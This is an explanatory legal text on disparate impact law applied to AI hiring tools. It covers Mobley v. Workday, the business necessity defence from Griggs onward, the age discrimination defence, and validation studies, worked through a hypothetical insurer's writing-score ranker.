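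The small employer fails the four-fifths rule, but the gap could easily be due to chance. A z of 1.4 does not show that its tool is fair, however, since a biased tool would often produce the same figure with so few applicants. Statisticians prefer an exact test, such as Fisher's, when the numbers are small, but no test can reliably detect bias from a handful of decisions.

At a very large employer, a difference of one percentage point can be statistically significant even though it easily passes the four-fifths rule. Courts disagree about whether a gap must also be big enough to matter in practice. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), about 1.3% of black police officers and cadets failed a hair drug test, compared with 0.3% of white ones. The city pointed out that nearly everyone in both groups passed. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, held that the statistically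 significant difference was enough for a prima facie case.

Both measures also cover only people who applied, so they miss anyone who was discouraged from applying, perhaps by a job advertisement that mentioned a writing test they expected to fail. For this reason, the Supreme Court accepted national figures on women's size in *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), which concerned height and weight minimums for Alabama prison guards. The applicant pool can also exaggerate a disparity. If the insurer had recruited widely in group B and attracted many people without the basic qualifications, group B's rate would fall even if the ranker treated equally qualified people alike.

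Nor does either number explain why group B scored lower. The insurer may say that the ranker merely recorded a real difference in writing skill, but that is an argument for the second step. In *Griggs* the Supreme Court linked black applicants' lower test scores to the inferior schooling they had received under segregation, and still made the employer justify the tests. What would defeat causation is evidence that something other than the ranker did the excluding, such as a licence requirement that the company applied first. An employer that proves this does not have to justify the ranker. (The Justice Department's 2026 opinion takes a stricter view of causation.)

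### Mobley's claim against the vendor

Derek Mobley is a black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that use Workday's screening software and has been rejected every time. He applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection by 1:50 a.m. He sued Workday in February 2023, but not any of the employers, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

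In January 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint, with permission to try again, because it did not identify a particular practice. She found it unclear "what or whose specific use of the tools" he was challenging, according to the law firm Proskauer (2024). She also found that his experience alone did not show a broad disparity.

The amended complaint did better in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), issued that July. Judge Lin accepted the use of Workday's algorithmic tools to screen applicants as a specific practice. Workday objected that the tools vary from one customer to the next, but she replied that Mobley had plausibly alleged a common component, since employers in many different industries had rejected him. She inferred a disparity from the rejection of all his applications,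 and causation from the number and timing of the rejections and his allegation that Workday had used biased training data.

All this happened at the stage where a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. It would be weak proof, because repeated rejections can happen even with a perfectly fair system. If an ordinary application had a 2% chance of passing the first screen, about 13 in every 100 people who sent 100 applications would fail every time. At a 5% chance, fewer than one in 100 would. Mobley needs data on how the tools scored other people.

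Judge Lin dismissed his intentional discrimination claims in the same order because he had argued only that Workday knew of its tools' effects. As in *Feeney*, that knowledge is not enough to show intent.

### When a vendor counts as an employer

Title VII applies to employers, and Workday was not Mobley's prospective employer. But the act, like the federal laws on age and disability discrimination, defines "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Judge Lin held in the 2024 order that a vendor is an agent if employers have delegated to it a function they traditionally perform themselves. Rejecting applicants and choosing whom to advance are such functions, whether a person or a program performs them.

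She contrasted this with a spreadsheet. If an employer uses one to sort applicants by birthdate and remove everyone over 40, the software's maker is not the employer's agent, because the software has no part in deciding whom to hire. Workday's tools, as Mobley described them, recommended some candidates and rejected others. She rejected his other theory, that Workday was an employment agency, because he had not shown that it finds candidates for employers.

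Part of her reasoning rests on a hypothetical in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically black colleges, and the employers who buy it don't know. Workday's lawyer conceded that those employers would not be liable for intentional discrimination, so without agent liability apparently nobody would be. This argument is persuasive for disparate treatment but weaker for the disparate impact claims that survived, because an employer can be liable for a tool's disparate impact whether or not it knows how the tool works. The wording of the statute supports her better than the hypothetical does, but this is one trial judge's reading, and she noted that the Ninth Circuit had not ruled on outside agents.

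### The age collective

In May 2025 Judge Lin let Mobley invite other people to join his age claim. Group claims under the federal age discrimination act are collective actions, which cover only people who sign up and are "similarly situated". She found enough similarity in a "unified policy" of using Workday's AI recommendation system to score, sort, rank or screen applicants (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, 2025).

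Workday argued that the collective had no members because the company does not recommend anyone. The judge pointed to Workday's Candidate Skills Match feature, which compares the skills in a job posting with those in an application and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Someone with a "low" score could count as having been denied a recommendation. Under her definition, an applicant was denied a recommendation if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application, the result was not a recommendation to hire, and either the employer received that result or Workday rejected the applicant automatically. She left the parties to work out which scores count as a recommendation.

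Members did not have to show that they were qualified. Qualification is part of the prima facie case for disparate treatment but not for disparate impact. People who want a court to stop a practice need only show that it denied them an equal chance to compete. Workday warned that 1.1 billion applications had been rejected through its software in the period and that hundreds of millions of people might be able to join. Judge Lin replied that the breadth of the alleged discrimination was no reason to keep its possible victims uninformed.

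The definition excluded anyone whom an employer had screened only by its own criteria, even if the employer used Workday's software to do so. Workday would then be no different from the maker of the spreadsheet.

### Three features or one practice

On 29 July 2025 Judge Lin expanded the collective beyond Candidate Skills Match to include HiredScore applicants. Workday had bought HiredScore, whose software has two AI features, in April 2024. Spotlight matches candidates to a job opening, and Fetch searches existing employees and previously unsuccessful applicants for people who might suit another role. HR Dive reported that Workday argued HiredScore was a distinct product that ran on different technology. According to PPC Land's *Workday faces bigger discrimination lawsuit* (2025), Judge Lin left the differences between the scoring algorithms for the decertification stage, when a judge looks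 at the evidence and may break a collective up.

The features differ in legally relevant ways. Candidate Skills Match looks mainly at skills, while Spotlight also considers location, years of experience and education, which could disadvantage different groups. With Fetch, a recruiter may never hear of someone who would have suited another opening, and that person may never find out. Fetch does not screen people out of jobs they have applied for.

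In September, Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reported that the plaintiffs were also seeking a class action, which would cover people without requiring them to sign up. Workday responded on 10 November with two filings, summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). One opposes the classes, and the other asks the judge to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Workday argues that two companies built the three features and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. It says the proposed classes, for race, sex, age and disability discrimination claims, would cover millions of applicants at hundreds of employers.

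Whether applicants can sue together over Workday's AI will depend largely on whether it is more like a single biased test or many separate decisions by managers. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue together over pay and promotion, because thousands of local managers had used their own discretion. But it accepted that everyone who took the same biased test could sue together. In her 2025 order, Judge Lin placed Workday's AI nearer to the biased test. But three separately built features, which customers configure for themselves, look more like at least three tests, and perhaps many more.

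The plaintiffs can answer that what matters is whether the features share something that causes the harm. If all three favored candidates who resembled recent hires, for example, the fact that different engineers wrote the code would matter little. They would need to prove it, though, and a shared brand name is not evidence of a shared mechanism. The exception for inseparable elements is unlikely to help, because Workday can tell which customers switched on which feature. For the age claim it is probably not available at all. Congress wrote it into Title VII, and the Supreme Court held in *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005) that the older *Wards Cove* rules still govern age cases. (The defence to an age claim is different too.)

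Judge Lin correctly wrote that a unified policy can have a net disparate impact even if some employers show none, but combining employers' figures can also produce a gap that exists at none of them. Suppose one employer's tool recommends half of all applicants and another's recommends a tenth, regardless of age. If 300 younger and 100 older people apply to the first, and 100 younger and 300 older people apply to the second, the pooled rates are 40% for younger applicants and 20% for older ones. The impact ratio is 0.50, although age made no difference at either company. An expert can avoid this problem by comparing applicants for the same job and then combining the results.

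According to Bot Mutiny, Workday argues in its November filings that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the plaintiffs' data do not record it, and declined to give an opinion on causation. Workday also says that for most of the people who joined the case, there is no evidence its AI ever scored them. If this is accurate, it seriously weakens the age claim, which has so far rested mostly on allegations.

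Workday also argues, less convincingly, that people who joined the suit describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. Most applications to any employer end in one or the other. A useful test would compare the success rates of older and younger applicants, with the features on and with them off.

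### The 2026 rulings

None of the rulings so far settles whether the tools discriminate. On 6 March 2026 Judge Lin held that job applicants, not only employees, can bring disparate impact claims under the age discrimination act. The federal appeals courts for the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits had held the opposite (HR Dive, 2026). If a higher court agreed with them, the collective action over age would fail, but the race and sex claims would not, because Title VII explicitly mentions applicants. Lin also dismissed some California claims and one plaintiff's disability claim, but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them. Bussing (2026), in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, thought the order changed very little and expected the plaintiffs simply to rewrite the complaint.

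They did, and on 22 June Judge Lin let both sets of claims go ahead. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026) report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she rejected Workday's argument that its liability under California's employment discrimination law must depend on its customers' liability. Under that law, an agent is directly liable for what it does on an employer's behalf. She struck out a new theory that Workday was liable for using the same procedures to hire its own staff, because the plaintiffs did not have permission to add it.

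The hearing on both November motions is set for 9 March 2027. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, described the motion to break up the age collective as still pending on 25 November. If Workday wins that motion, the people who joined the collective would have to sue individually, which few could afford, but the ruling that a vendor can be an agent would stand.

### Vendor, employer or both

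Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions" the plaintiffs challenge, and says that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject. If so, a court would have to decide job by job whether Workday acted as an agent. The argument may protect Workday, but it puts responsibility for the results on Workday's customers. More than 11,500 organizations use its software.

When a vendor is liable as an employer's agent, the employer can be liable for the same rejection. Judge Lin started from the principle that an employer cannot escape liability by handing its hiring to someone else, and an employer that uses a tool's scores is using an employment practice, whoever built the tool. Connecticut has gone further by statute. Mills reports that employers there have been barred since October 2026 from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim. Mobley probably sued only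 the vendor, Workday, because he was complaining of more than 100 rejections by a wide range of employers that all used it.

A hiring tool can exclude older people through a neutral feature such as graduation year, without any record of their age. Workday's statement to HR Dive that its AI tools "are not trained to use — or even identify — protected characteristics" therefore does not rebut a disparate impact claim.

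The insurer's case is simpler on every point. The insurer used one model with one cut-off and recorded every score, so its applicant does not have to prove that several products are really one practice. If the insurer bought the ranker from a vendor, she could sue the insurer for using it and try to sue the vendor too. On Judge Lin's reasoning, she would have a fair argument against the vendor, because its model evaluated the writing and those evaluations determined who got an interview. The vendor would reply that the insurer chose the cut-off and could have ignored the scores. The vendor would have a much better defence if its software had only counted words and the insurer had decided to reject short statements.

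## What an employer must show to prove business necessity

Once an applicant has proved that a hiring tool causes a disparate impact, the employer must prove that the tool is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Congress put those words into Title VII in 1991 without defining them. It referred courts to the Supreme Court's earlier decisions, which describe the required link between a practice and a job in several ways. Appeals courts still disagree about how close that link must be.

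### Griggs and the diploma rule

The Supreme Court first adopted business necessity as the test in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power's station in Draper, North Carolina, had 95 employees, 14 of them black. Until 1965 the company let black employees work only in the Labor Department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in the other four departments. It had required a high school diploma for most jobs outside Labor since 1955. On 2 July 1965, the day Title VII took effect, it also began to require new employees outside Labor to pass the Wonderlic test, which is meant to measure general intelligence, and the Bennett test of mechanical comprehension. The pass marks were close to the national median for high school graduates, so about half of all graduates would have failed.

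In North Carolina, 34% of white men had finished high school by 1960, compared with 12% of black men. In another case, the EEOC found that 58% of white candidates and 6% of black candidates passed a set of tests that included these two.

The lower courts found that Duke Power had not adopted the rules in order to discriminate. It had offered to pay two-thirds of the cost of high school classes for its employees. The Supreme Court did not dispute this finding, but it ruled against the company without dissent. "The touchstone is business necessity," Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote. In the next sentence, though, he condemned only practices that an employer cannot show "to be related to job performance". He went on to require a "manifest relationship to the employment in question", and near the end he asked for "a reasonable measure of job performance". These phrases set different standards,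 because an employer could have several reasonable measures to choose from without any one of them being necessary.

Duke Power failed every version of the standard, so the Court did not have to choose among them. Burger wrote that a test must "measure the person for the job and not the person in the abstract", but the company had not seriously studied whether the diploma or the tests were related to the work. A vice president testified that the company thought they would improve the general quality of its workforce. White employees hired before the diploma rule were still doing their jobs well and winning promotions.

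Duke Power also relied on a provision that lets employers use any "professionally developed ability test" that is not designed, intended or used to discriminate. The Court agreed with the EEOC that the provision protects only job-related tests. Under the agency's guidelines, a test does not become lawful just because an expert firm wrote it. For the same reason, an employer that buys a hiring model cannot justify it by pointing to the vendor's reputation.

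### Albemarle, Dothard and Beazer

The Court considered the Wonderlic test again in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975). A North Carolina paper mill had adopted the test because it believed that newer and more complex machinery required more verbal intelligence. This was plausible, but some white employees in high-ranking jobs could not pass the test. The Court held that an employer had to show, by professionally acceptable methods, that its test was "predictive of or significantly correlated with important elements of work behavior". The mill had commissioned a validation study, which gathers evidence that a test measures or predicts something the job requires, but the Court found the study too flawed to meet this standard.

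*Albemarle* also limited when an employer can test for abilities that only a later promotion would require, a question *Griggs* had left open. The Court allowed this only if most new employees would probably reach the higher job within a reasonable time. The invented insurer therefore could not defend its ranker by saying that a few of its claims correspondents eventually become managers who write long reports.

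The Court used its strictest wording in *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), writing in a footnote that a practice with a discriminatory effect must be "necessary to safe and efficient job performance". Alabama had rejected Dianne Rawlinson for a job as a prison guard because she weighed less than 120 pounds. Together with a minimum height of 5 feet 2 inches, the weight rule excluded about 41% of American women and less than 1% of men. Alabama said that guards had to be strong, but it offered no evidence of how much strength they needed or how height and weight were related to strength. The Court suggested that the state test strength directly.

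Justice William Rehnquist agreed with the result but thought Alabama might have won with a better argument. He suggested that tall, heavy guards might keep order partly by looking strong, an argument the state had never made at trial. He thought an employer could meet its burden with legal arguments alone, and cited *McDonnell Douglas* for the duty to give a job-related reason. This was an early example of a justice borrowing from the defence to intentional discrimination.

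Two years later, the U.S. Supreme Court was much more lenient in *New York City Transit Authority v. Beazer* (1979). The authority refused to employ anyone taking methadone, a treatment for heroin addiction. The trial judge found that many people who had been in treatment for a year were as employable as anyone else, and that black and Hispanic people made up more than 60% of the city's methadone patients. The Supreme Court thought the statistics were weak because they included little information about who had applied for transit jobs. The Court held that even if the statistics were good enough, the authority had shown that its rule was "job related". In a footnote, it reasoned that the rule significantly served safety and efficiency, even for jobs where those goals did not require it.

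A rule that excluded many capable people from jobs where safety was not at stake would have been hard to call necessary under *Dothard*'s footnote. But *Beazer* is a weaker precedent than it looks, because the Court had already found the evidence of disparate impact inadequate and spent only a few lines on the defence.

### Wards Cove and the Civil Rights Act of 1991

The Court turned the lenient approach into a general rule in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio*, a 1989 case about Alaskan salmon canneries. It held, by five votes to four, that a practice is justified if it "serves, in a significant way, the legitimate employment goals" of the employer. A flimsy justification was not enough, because an employer could use one to disguise discrimination. But the practice did not have to be "essential" or "indispensable", a test the majority thought almost no employer could pass. The federal government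 had suggested nearly the same rule in its brief, *Wards Cove Packing Company, Inc. v. Atonio Brief Amicus Curiae*, under which a practice would be justified if it "significantly serves legitimate business goals".

The majority also reduced the employer's burden to one of production. It wrote that any mention of a burden of proof in earlier decisions should have been understood to mean only a duty to produce evidence. It relied partly on *Burdine*, which had set the same rule for intentional discrimination. Justice Harry Blackmun, dissenting, accused a "bare majority" of taking "three major strides backwards".

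Congress tried to reverse the decision in 1990 with a bill that defined business necessity as a significant relationship to successful job performance. President George H. W. Bush vetoed it, saying it would push employers to adopt quotas, and the Senate fell one vote short of overriding him. The compromise that became law in 1991 left out this definition.

The Civil Rights Act of 1991 clearly returned the burden of persuasion to the employer, but its effect on the standard itself is less clear. One of its stated purposes, which Open Casebook reproduces, is "to codify the concepts of 'business necessity' and 'job related'" from *Griggs* and the Court's other decisions before *Wards Cove*. The operative words of the defence closely follow the Americans with Disabilities Act, which Congress had passed the year before, and neither act defines them.

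Section 105(b) of the 1991 act bars courts from interpreting business necessity through the speeches and committee reports they often use to clarify vague phrases. Senators had given conflicting accounts of the compromise, and the section allows courts to consult only the sponsors' interpretive memorandum, published in the *Congressional Record* of 25 October 1991. On the meaning of the defence, the memorandum only repeats that the terms reflect *Griggs* and the other decisions before *Wards Cove*. Judges are therefore left with *Dothard*, which supports a strict reading, and *Beazer*, which supports a lenient one.

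The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the Justice Department opinion discussed earlier, treats the 1991 act as overriding *Wards Cove* on the burden of persuasion and argues for a very lenient standard. But Congress told courts to use the decisions that came before *Wards Cove*, and it would have had little reason to do so if it had been content with that case's definition of the defence.

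### The Third Circuit's minimum-qualifications test

The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, adopted one of the strictest readings of business necessity in *Lanning v. SEPTA* (1999). SEPTA, the public transport authority for the Philadelphia area, required applicants for its transit police to run 1.5 miles in 12 minutes. Almost 60% of the men passed, compared with 12% of the women. SEPTA had a study by a fitness expert, and the trial judge accepted that fitter officers generally did better.

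The appeals court held that this was not enough to justify the cutoff. An employer that uses a pass mark with a disparate impact must show that it measures "the minimum qualifications necessary" for doing the job successfully. The court reasoned that extra aerobic fitness might well make an officer better, but an employer could say the same about almost any desirable quality and then set the pass mark as high as it liked. SEPTA's own experience also counted against it. Many of its serving officers had failed its fitness tests, and one woman it had hired by mistake after she failed the run had gone on to earn commendations.

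SEPTA won when the case came back in 2002. It had evidence that people who passed the run had a 70% to 90% chance of meeting the physical standards of the job, while those who failed had a 5% to 20% chance. The court accepted this, with one judge dissenting. The Third Circuit's test is therefore less severe than the word "minimum" suggests. An employer has to show that people above the cutoff are likely to be able to do the job and that those below it are unlikely to, but it does not have to prove that everyone below it would fail.

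The court adapted its test in *El v. SEPTA* (2007). Douglas El, who was black, was training to drive disabled passengers for a SEPTA contractor when the contractor discovered that he had a murder conviction. He had committed the crime in a gang fight 40 years earlier, when he was 15. SEPTA barred anyone with a violent conviction from driving its passengers. A test based on minimum qualifications did not fit this rule well, because nobody doubted that El could drive. The court asked instead whether the policy accurately distinguished people who posed an unacceptable risk from those who did not.

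The court doubted that a lifetime ban was justified and warned that common sense alone would not be enough to justify one. El still lost without a trial, because SEPTA had submitted expert reports on reoffending and he had not produced an expert to contradict them. The court suggested that a rebuttal expert might have changed the result. A strict standard therefore helps an applicant only if she can answer the employer's evidence, which in a case about a hiring model usually means paying for her own expert.

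### Circuits that ask for a significant relationship

Other circuits require a significant relationship between the practice and the job, but don't require the practice to measure minimum qualifications. The Ninth Circuit divided *Albemarle*'s standard into three steps in *Craig v. County of Los Angeles* (1980), and used them again in 2000, after the Civil Rights Act of 1991. The employer has to specify the trait it wants to measure, establish that the trait is an important element of the work, and show by professionally acceptable methods that its test predicts or significantly correlates with that element.

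The First Circuit's second ruling on Boston's hair drug test, in 2016, shows how an employer can succeed under a standard of this kind. Police officers must not use illegal drugs, and a positive result was good evidence that an officer had used them. The city did not need a perfect test. (The court still sent the case back, so that a jury could consider whether Boston had refused a less discriminatory alternative.)

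The Eighth Circuit was harder to satisfy in *EEOC v. Dial Corp.* (2006). Dial had introduced a strength test at a sausage factory where workers lifted heavy rods of meat, and the share of women among its new employees fell from 46% to 15%. The company said the test had reduced injuries. The court upheld a ruling against Dial because the test was harder than the work, injuries had begun to fall before the test was introduced, and women had been injured less often than men in two of the three previous years.

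Some courts have also adjusted the standard to the facts of the case. UpCounsel's *LECTL* (2025), an updated version of a 1990s article for police managers, quotes one court as saying that "the greater the test's adverse impact, the higher the correlation" it would require. Another court thought employers should have a lighter burden when hiring an unqualified person would put lives at risk. Both points would count against the insurer, because group B's interview rate was only 60% of group A's and a badly written claims letter rarely endangers anyone.

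The choice of standard could decide the insurer's case. Under *Craig*, the insurer would have to name a trait, such as the ability to write clearly, show that correspondents need it, and prove that the ranker's scores correlate with it. In Philadelphia, where *Lanning* applies, the insurer would also have to defend its interview cutoff. It interviewed the top 252 people because it wanted to hold that many interviews, and nothing so far suggests that the person ranked 253rd could not write an acceptable letter. The company could reply that *Lanning* concerned a fixed pass mark, whereas an employer with limited places must turn some capable people away.

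### How strict the standard should be

The wording of the act gives both employers and plaintiffs an argument. Congress required a practice to be "job related" and "consistent with business necessity", so the second phrase should add something to the first. But "consistent with" is weaker than "required by", and Congress knew the difference, because it used "required by business necessity" just below, in the subsection that bars business necessity as a defence to intentional discrimination.

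The best argument for a strict reading is that a loose one would allow almost any test. Intelligence, fitness and good writing are at least slightly useful in most jobs. If a slight statistical link to job performance were enough, Duke Power might have won with a better expert, and employers could go on excluding people for lacking abilities they would rarely use. The employer also knows the job and controls the data, so it can more easily find out whether its test is useful than a rejected applicant can.

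Opponents answer that employers are entitled to look for the best person, not merely an adequate one. *Griggs* supports them, because the Court said there that Congress did not want employers to prefer less qualified applicants because of their minority origins. The Court also quoted a 1964 memorandum in which two of the bill's Senate managers assured colleagues that an employer could "set his qualifications as high as he likes". The majority in *Wards Cove* worried that if employers could hardly ever justify a disparity, many would adopt quotas to protect themselves.

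The order of the steps also counts against the strictest readings of "necessity." After an employer proves business necessity, an applicant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative. If "necessity" meant that the business had no other way to meet its need, no such alternative could exist, and the third step Congress wrote would have no effect.

*Albemarle*'s standard fits these materials best. Congress told courts to follow that decision, and its standard requires evidence about important parts of the job without demanding that a practice be indispensable. *Lanning* is most persuasive where an employer rejects everyone below a fixed cutoff, because the employer is then treating those people as unable to do the job and should have some evidence that they are. It is less persuasive where an employer must choose ten people from a hundred capable applicants.

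The Supreme Court has not chosen between these readings since 1991. Hart (2011) wrote in *From Wards Cove to Ricci* that the greatest challenge to further progress toward equality at work was a Court "skeptical of—perhaps even hostile to" the goals of disparate impact theory. Anyone who agrees has good reason to leave the question to the appeals courts.

### Job related but not necessary

A practice can be related to a job without being consistent with business necessity. Suppose the insurer required its correspondents to type 100 words a minute. Typing is part of the job, so the requirement is job related in the ordinary sense. But if correspondents spend most of their time reading files and deciding what to write, someone who types 50 words a minute may finish as many letters as someone who types 100. Showing that correspondents need to type would therefore not be enough for the insurer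 to justify the speed requirement.

Courts do not always separate the two parts. *Griggs* explained business necessity in terms of job performance, and many later decisions treat the whole phrase as one test. The distinction is still useful in cases about scores, because an employer often has good evidence that an ability matters to the job but much less evidence of how much the job requires.

An employer will often say that a tool saves money. In *Robinson v. Lorillard Corp.* (1971), the Fourth Circuit held that cost alone did not decide whether a tobacco company could keep a seniority system that harmed black workers. Cost matters less at the second step, where the employer has to justify the practice it uses. It matters more at the third step, because a much more expensive alternative may not serve the employer's needs equally well.

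Convenience has a similar weakness as a justification. The insurer cannot easily interview 1,000 people, and the ranker cuts the number to 252 in minutes, but a lottery would save just as much time and would tend to give both groups the same interview rate. The need to cut numbers explains why the company screens applicants at all, but to justify screening them by writing score, it needs evidence that high scorers make better correspondents.

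Customers' tastes are not a safe justification either. UpCounsel's article describes a pizza company that required its delivery drivers to shave. The rule excluded more black men because they are more likely to have a skin condition that makes shaving harmful. A survey suggested that up to 20% of customers would react badly to a beard, but the company lost because a beard does not affect anyone's ability to make or deliver pizza. A fire department with the same rule won because a beard can break the seal on a firefighter's breathing mask. An insurer that said customers expect polished letters would have a stronger case than the pizza company but a weaker one than the fire department. Writing letters is the work itself, but that work depends less on elegant prose than on letters that customers can understand.

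The value of predictive accuracy as proof depends on what the model predicts. A model could accurately predict which applicants the insurer's recruiters would have liked without predicting who writes good letters. *Albemarle* requires a link to important elements of the work, and the recruiters' opinions are not part of the correspondents' work. The correlation between scores and job performance can also be too weak to matter. With tens of thousands of employees, even a tiny correlation would be statistically significant, although choosing people by score would barely improve the quality of their letters.

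### The easier defence to age claims

The Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967, which protects people aged 40 and over, has no business necessity defence. It instead allows an employer to act on "reasonable factors other than age".

In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), police officers over 40 in Jackson, Mississippi, challenged a pay plan that gave proportionately larger raises to officers with less than five years' service, most of whom were younger. The Supreme Court held that the age act does allow disparate impact claims, but it ruled against the officers. They had not identified a particular practice within the plan that harmed older officers, and the city had a reasonable aim, which was to match what nearby police forces paid junior officers. The city might have had other ways to do this. The Court said that it did not matter, because the employer's choice had only to be reasonable.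 (*Wards Cove* still governs age cases because Congress left this part of the age act alone in 1991.)

In *Meacham v. Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory* (2008), the Court held that the employer has the burdens of production and persuasion on the defence that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. It also held that the business necessity test does not apply in age discrimination cases. Knolls, a government contractor, had to reduce its workforce and asked managers to score employees on performance, flexibility and critical skills, with points added for years of service. Of the 31 people it laid off, 30 were at least 40 years old.

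| | Title VII claim, such as race or national origin | Age claim |
|---|---|---|
| What the employer must prove | The practice is job related for the position and consistent with business necessity | The employer relied on a reasonable factor other than age |
| Who has the burden of persuasion | The employer | The employer |
| Whether a less discriminatory alternative can defeat the defence | Yes, if the employer refuses to adopt it | No, because the employer's choice only has to be reasonable |

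The age defence is easier to prove than business necessity, but harder to meet than the employer's burden under *McDonnell Douglas*, because the employer's reason must be reasonable as well as nondiscriminatory. A 2012 EEOC rule listed considerations for judging reasonableness, including how the factor the employer used relates to its stated purpose, how accurately the employer applied that factor, and whether the employer assessed the harm to older workers and tried to reduce it.

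The same tool can therefore be lawful as to age but unlawful as to race or national origin. Suppose the insurer's ranker also gives lower scores to applicants over 40, because it marks down formal phrases that were common in business letters when those applicants were trained. The company testifies that it wants plain, modern letters and chose the ranker after comparing its scores with a few dozen sample letters. A judge could well find that reasonable and reject the age claim. The same evidence might not satisfy *Albemarle* if an applicant from group B sues over national origin, because a quick comparison falls far short of professional proof that the scores predict good work. Even if the evidence were enough, the applicant could still propose a less discriminatory way to choose interviewees.

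The difference matters in *Mobley*, where the plaintiffs challenge the same Workday features over age and race, among other grounds. A finding that the features rely on reasonable factors could defeat the age claim, but it would not establish business necessity for the race claim. An employer that expects both claims is safer collecting the evidence that Title VII requires, because proof that a tool is closely related to the job will usually also show that using it was reasonable.

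## Validation studies and court rulings on reading and writing tests

An employer that has to justify a scored test usually relies on a validation study. Under *General standards for validity studies* (2008), a section of the Uniform Guidelines (29 C.F.R. part 1607), an employer may use any of three kinds. A criterion-related study compares people's scores with how well they do the job. A content study tries to show that the test is a fair sample of the job's tasks. A construct study tries to show that the test measures an underlying trait, such as spatial ability, and that people need the trait to do the job well.

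Judges do not have to follow the guidelines, and the federal government plans to rescind them. But the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, has called them the "primary yardstick" for a validation study. *Gulino, et al v. Board of Education, et al* (Wood, 2015) applied that standard to New York's teacher tests.

### Comparing scores with job performance

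For a criterion-related study, an employer needs a test score and a measure of job performance, called the criterion, for each person in a sample. The criterion can be a count, such as errors or absences, or a supervisor's rating, but it has to reflect important parts of the job. Some employers test applicants, hire without looking at the scores, and measure the new employees' work later. Testing current employees is quicker.

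The employer then computes a correlation coefficient, r, which runs from −1 to 1. An r of 0 means there is no straight-line relationship between scores and performance, and an r of 1 means they rise together perfectly. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Technical standards for validity studies* (2000), federal agencies generally accept that a test is related to the criterion if r is statistically significant at the 0.05 (one-in-twenty) level. They set no minimum r, but they look closely at a weak correlation from a large sample if the test has a large adverse impact. They are also wary when an employer relies on a single test that relates to only one of many duties.

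Supervisors who know the test scores can spoil a validation study, because a high score may influence their ratings. If a vendor tries 20 independent features of people's writing, none of them related to job performance, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to predict it at the 0.05 significance level. The usual safeguard is cross-validation, in which the vendor picks the features using one group of employees and checks them on another. A study can also miss a real relationship if the sample is too small, which leaves the employer without proof even if its test is good.

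### Sampling the work itself

Orrick (1996), in *Ass'n of Mexican-American Educators v. California*, explained content validation with the classic example of a typing test for typists, whose relevance to the job is clear without a correlation. The employer starts with a job analysis, which identifies the important tasks and rates their importance, usually by watching and questioning people who do the work. Experts then judge whether each part of the test calls for a skill that those tasks require. The calculations are simple, mostly average ratings and the share of experts who agree, plus an estimate, where feasible, of how consistently the test measures the same person.

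Content validation does not suit tests of traits that an employer has to infer, such as intelligence, judgment or personality, or tests of skills that new employees will learn on the job. It also gets weaker as the test becomes less like the work. The hypothetical insurer asks applicants for a 300-word statement, but its correspondents read a claim file, decide what the customer needs to know and explain it in a letter. Both tasks require clear sentences, but the statement does not test most of what makes the letters difficult.

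### Measuring a trait

In a construct study, the employer names and defines a trait, shows with data that the test measures it, and shows that people with more of it do important parts of the job better. The last step normally also requires a criterion-related study, so the employer computes several correlations instead of one. The study fails if any step is missing. For example, a vocabulary test might measure verbal intelligence very well, but the study would fail if verbal intelligence made no difference to the work.

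The choice between content and construct validation often decides who wins, as the Second Circuit said in *Guardians* (1980), a challenge to a New York City police exam. The court found that content validation is generally feasible and construct validation frequently impossible, and it refused to draw a sharp line between them. Instead, it placed abilities on a scale from general intelligence, which helps in almost any job, to skills used in only one job, such as Wood's example of hitting a 95-mile-an-hour fastball. The more general the ability, the more rigorous the content evidence must be, and abilities equally relevant to practically every job require construct validation.

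Writing is a relatively general skill. A test of whether someone can explain a refused claim to a customer would be easier to defend by its content than a test of whether someone writes well.

### The insurer's study

Suppose the insurer tries a criterion-related study. It asks 150 of its current correspondents to write a 300-word statement, scores the statements with the ranker, and compares the scores with supervisors' ratings of each person's performance. The supervisors do not see the scores. The correlation is 0.20. A t-test shows whether chance could easily explain a correlation of that size among n employees:

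t = r√(n − 2) ÷ √(1 − r²) = 0.20 × √148 ÷ √0.96 ≈ 2.5

With 150 people, any t above about 1.98 is significant at the 0.05 level, so the insurer's result passes. With only 50 people, the same correlation would have given a t of 1.4, which is too low for the company to use as proof.

The relationship is still weak. The scores account for 4% of the variation in performance ratings, which is the square of r. The rest comes from other things that affect ratings, including errors in the ratings themselves. The estimate is also rough, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.04 to 0.35, so the true correlation could be close to zero or nearly twice what the company found.

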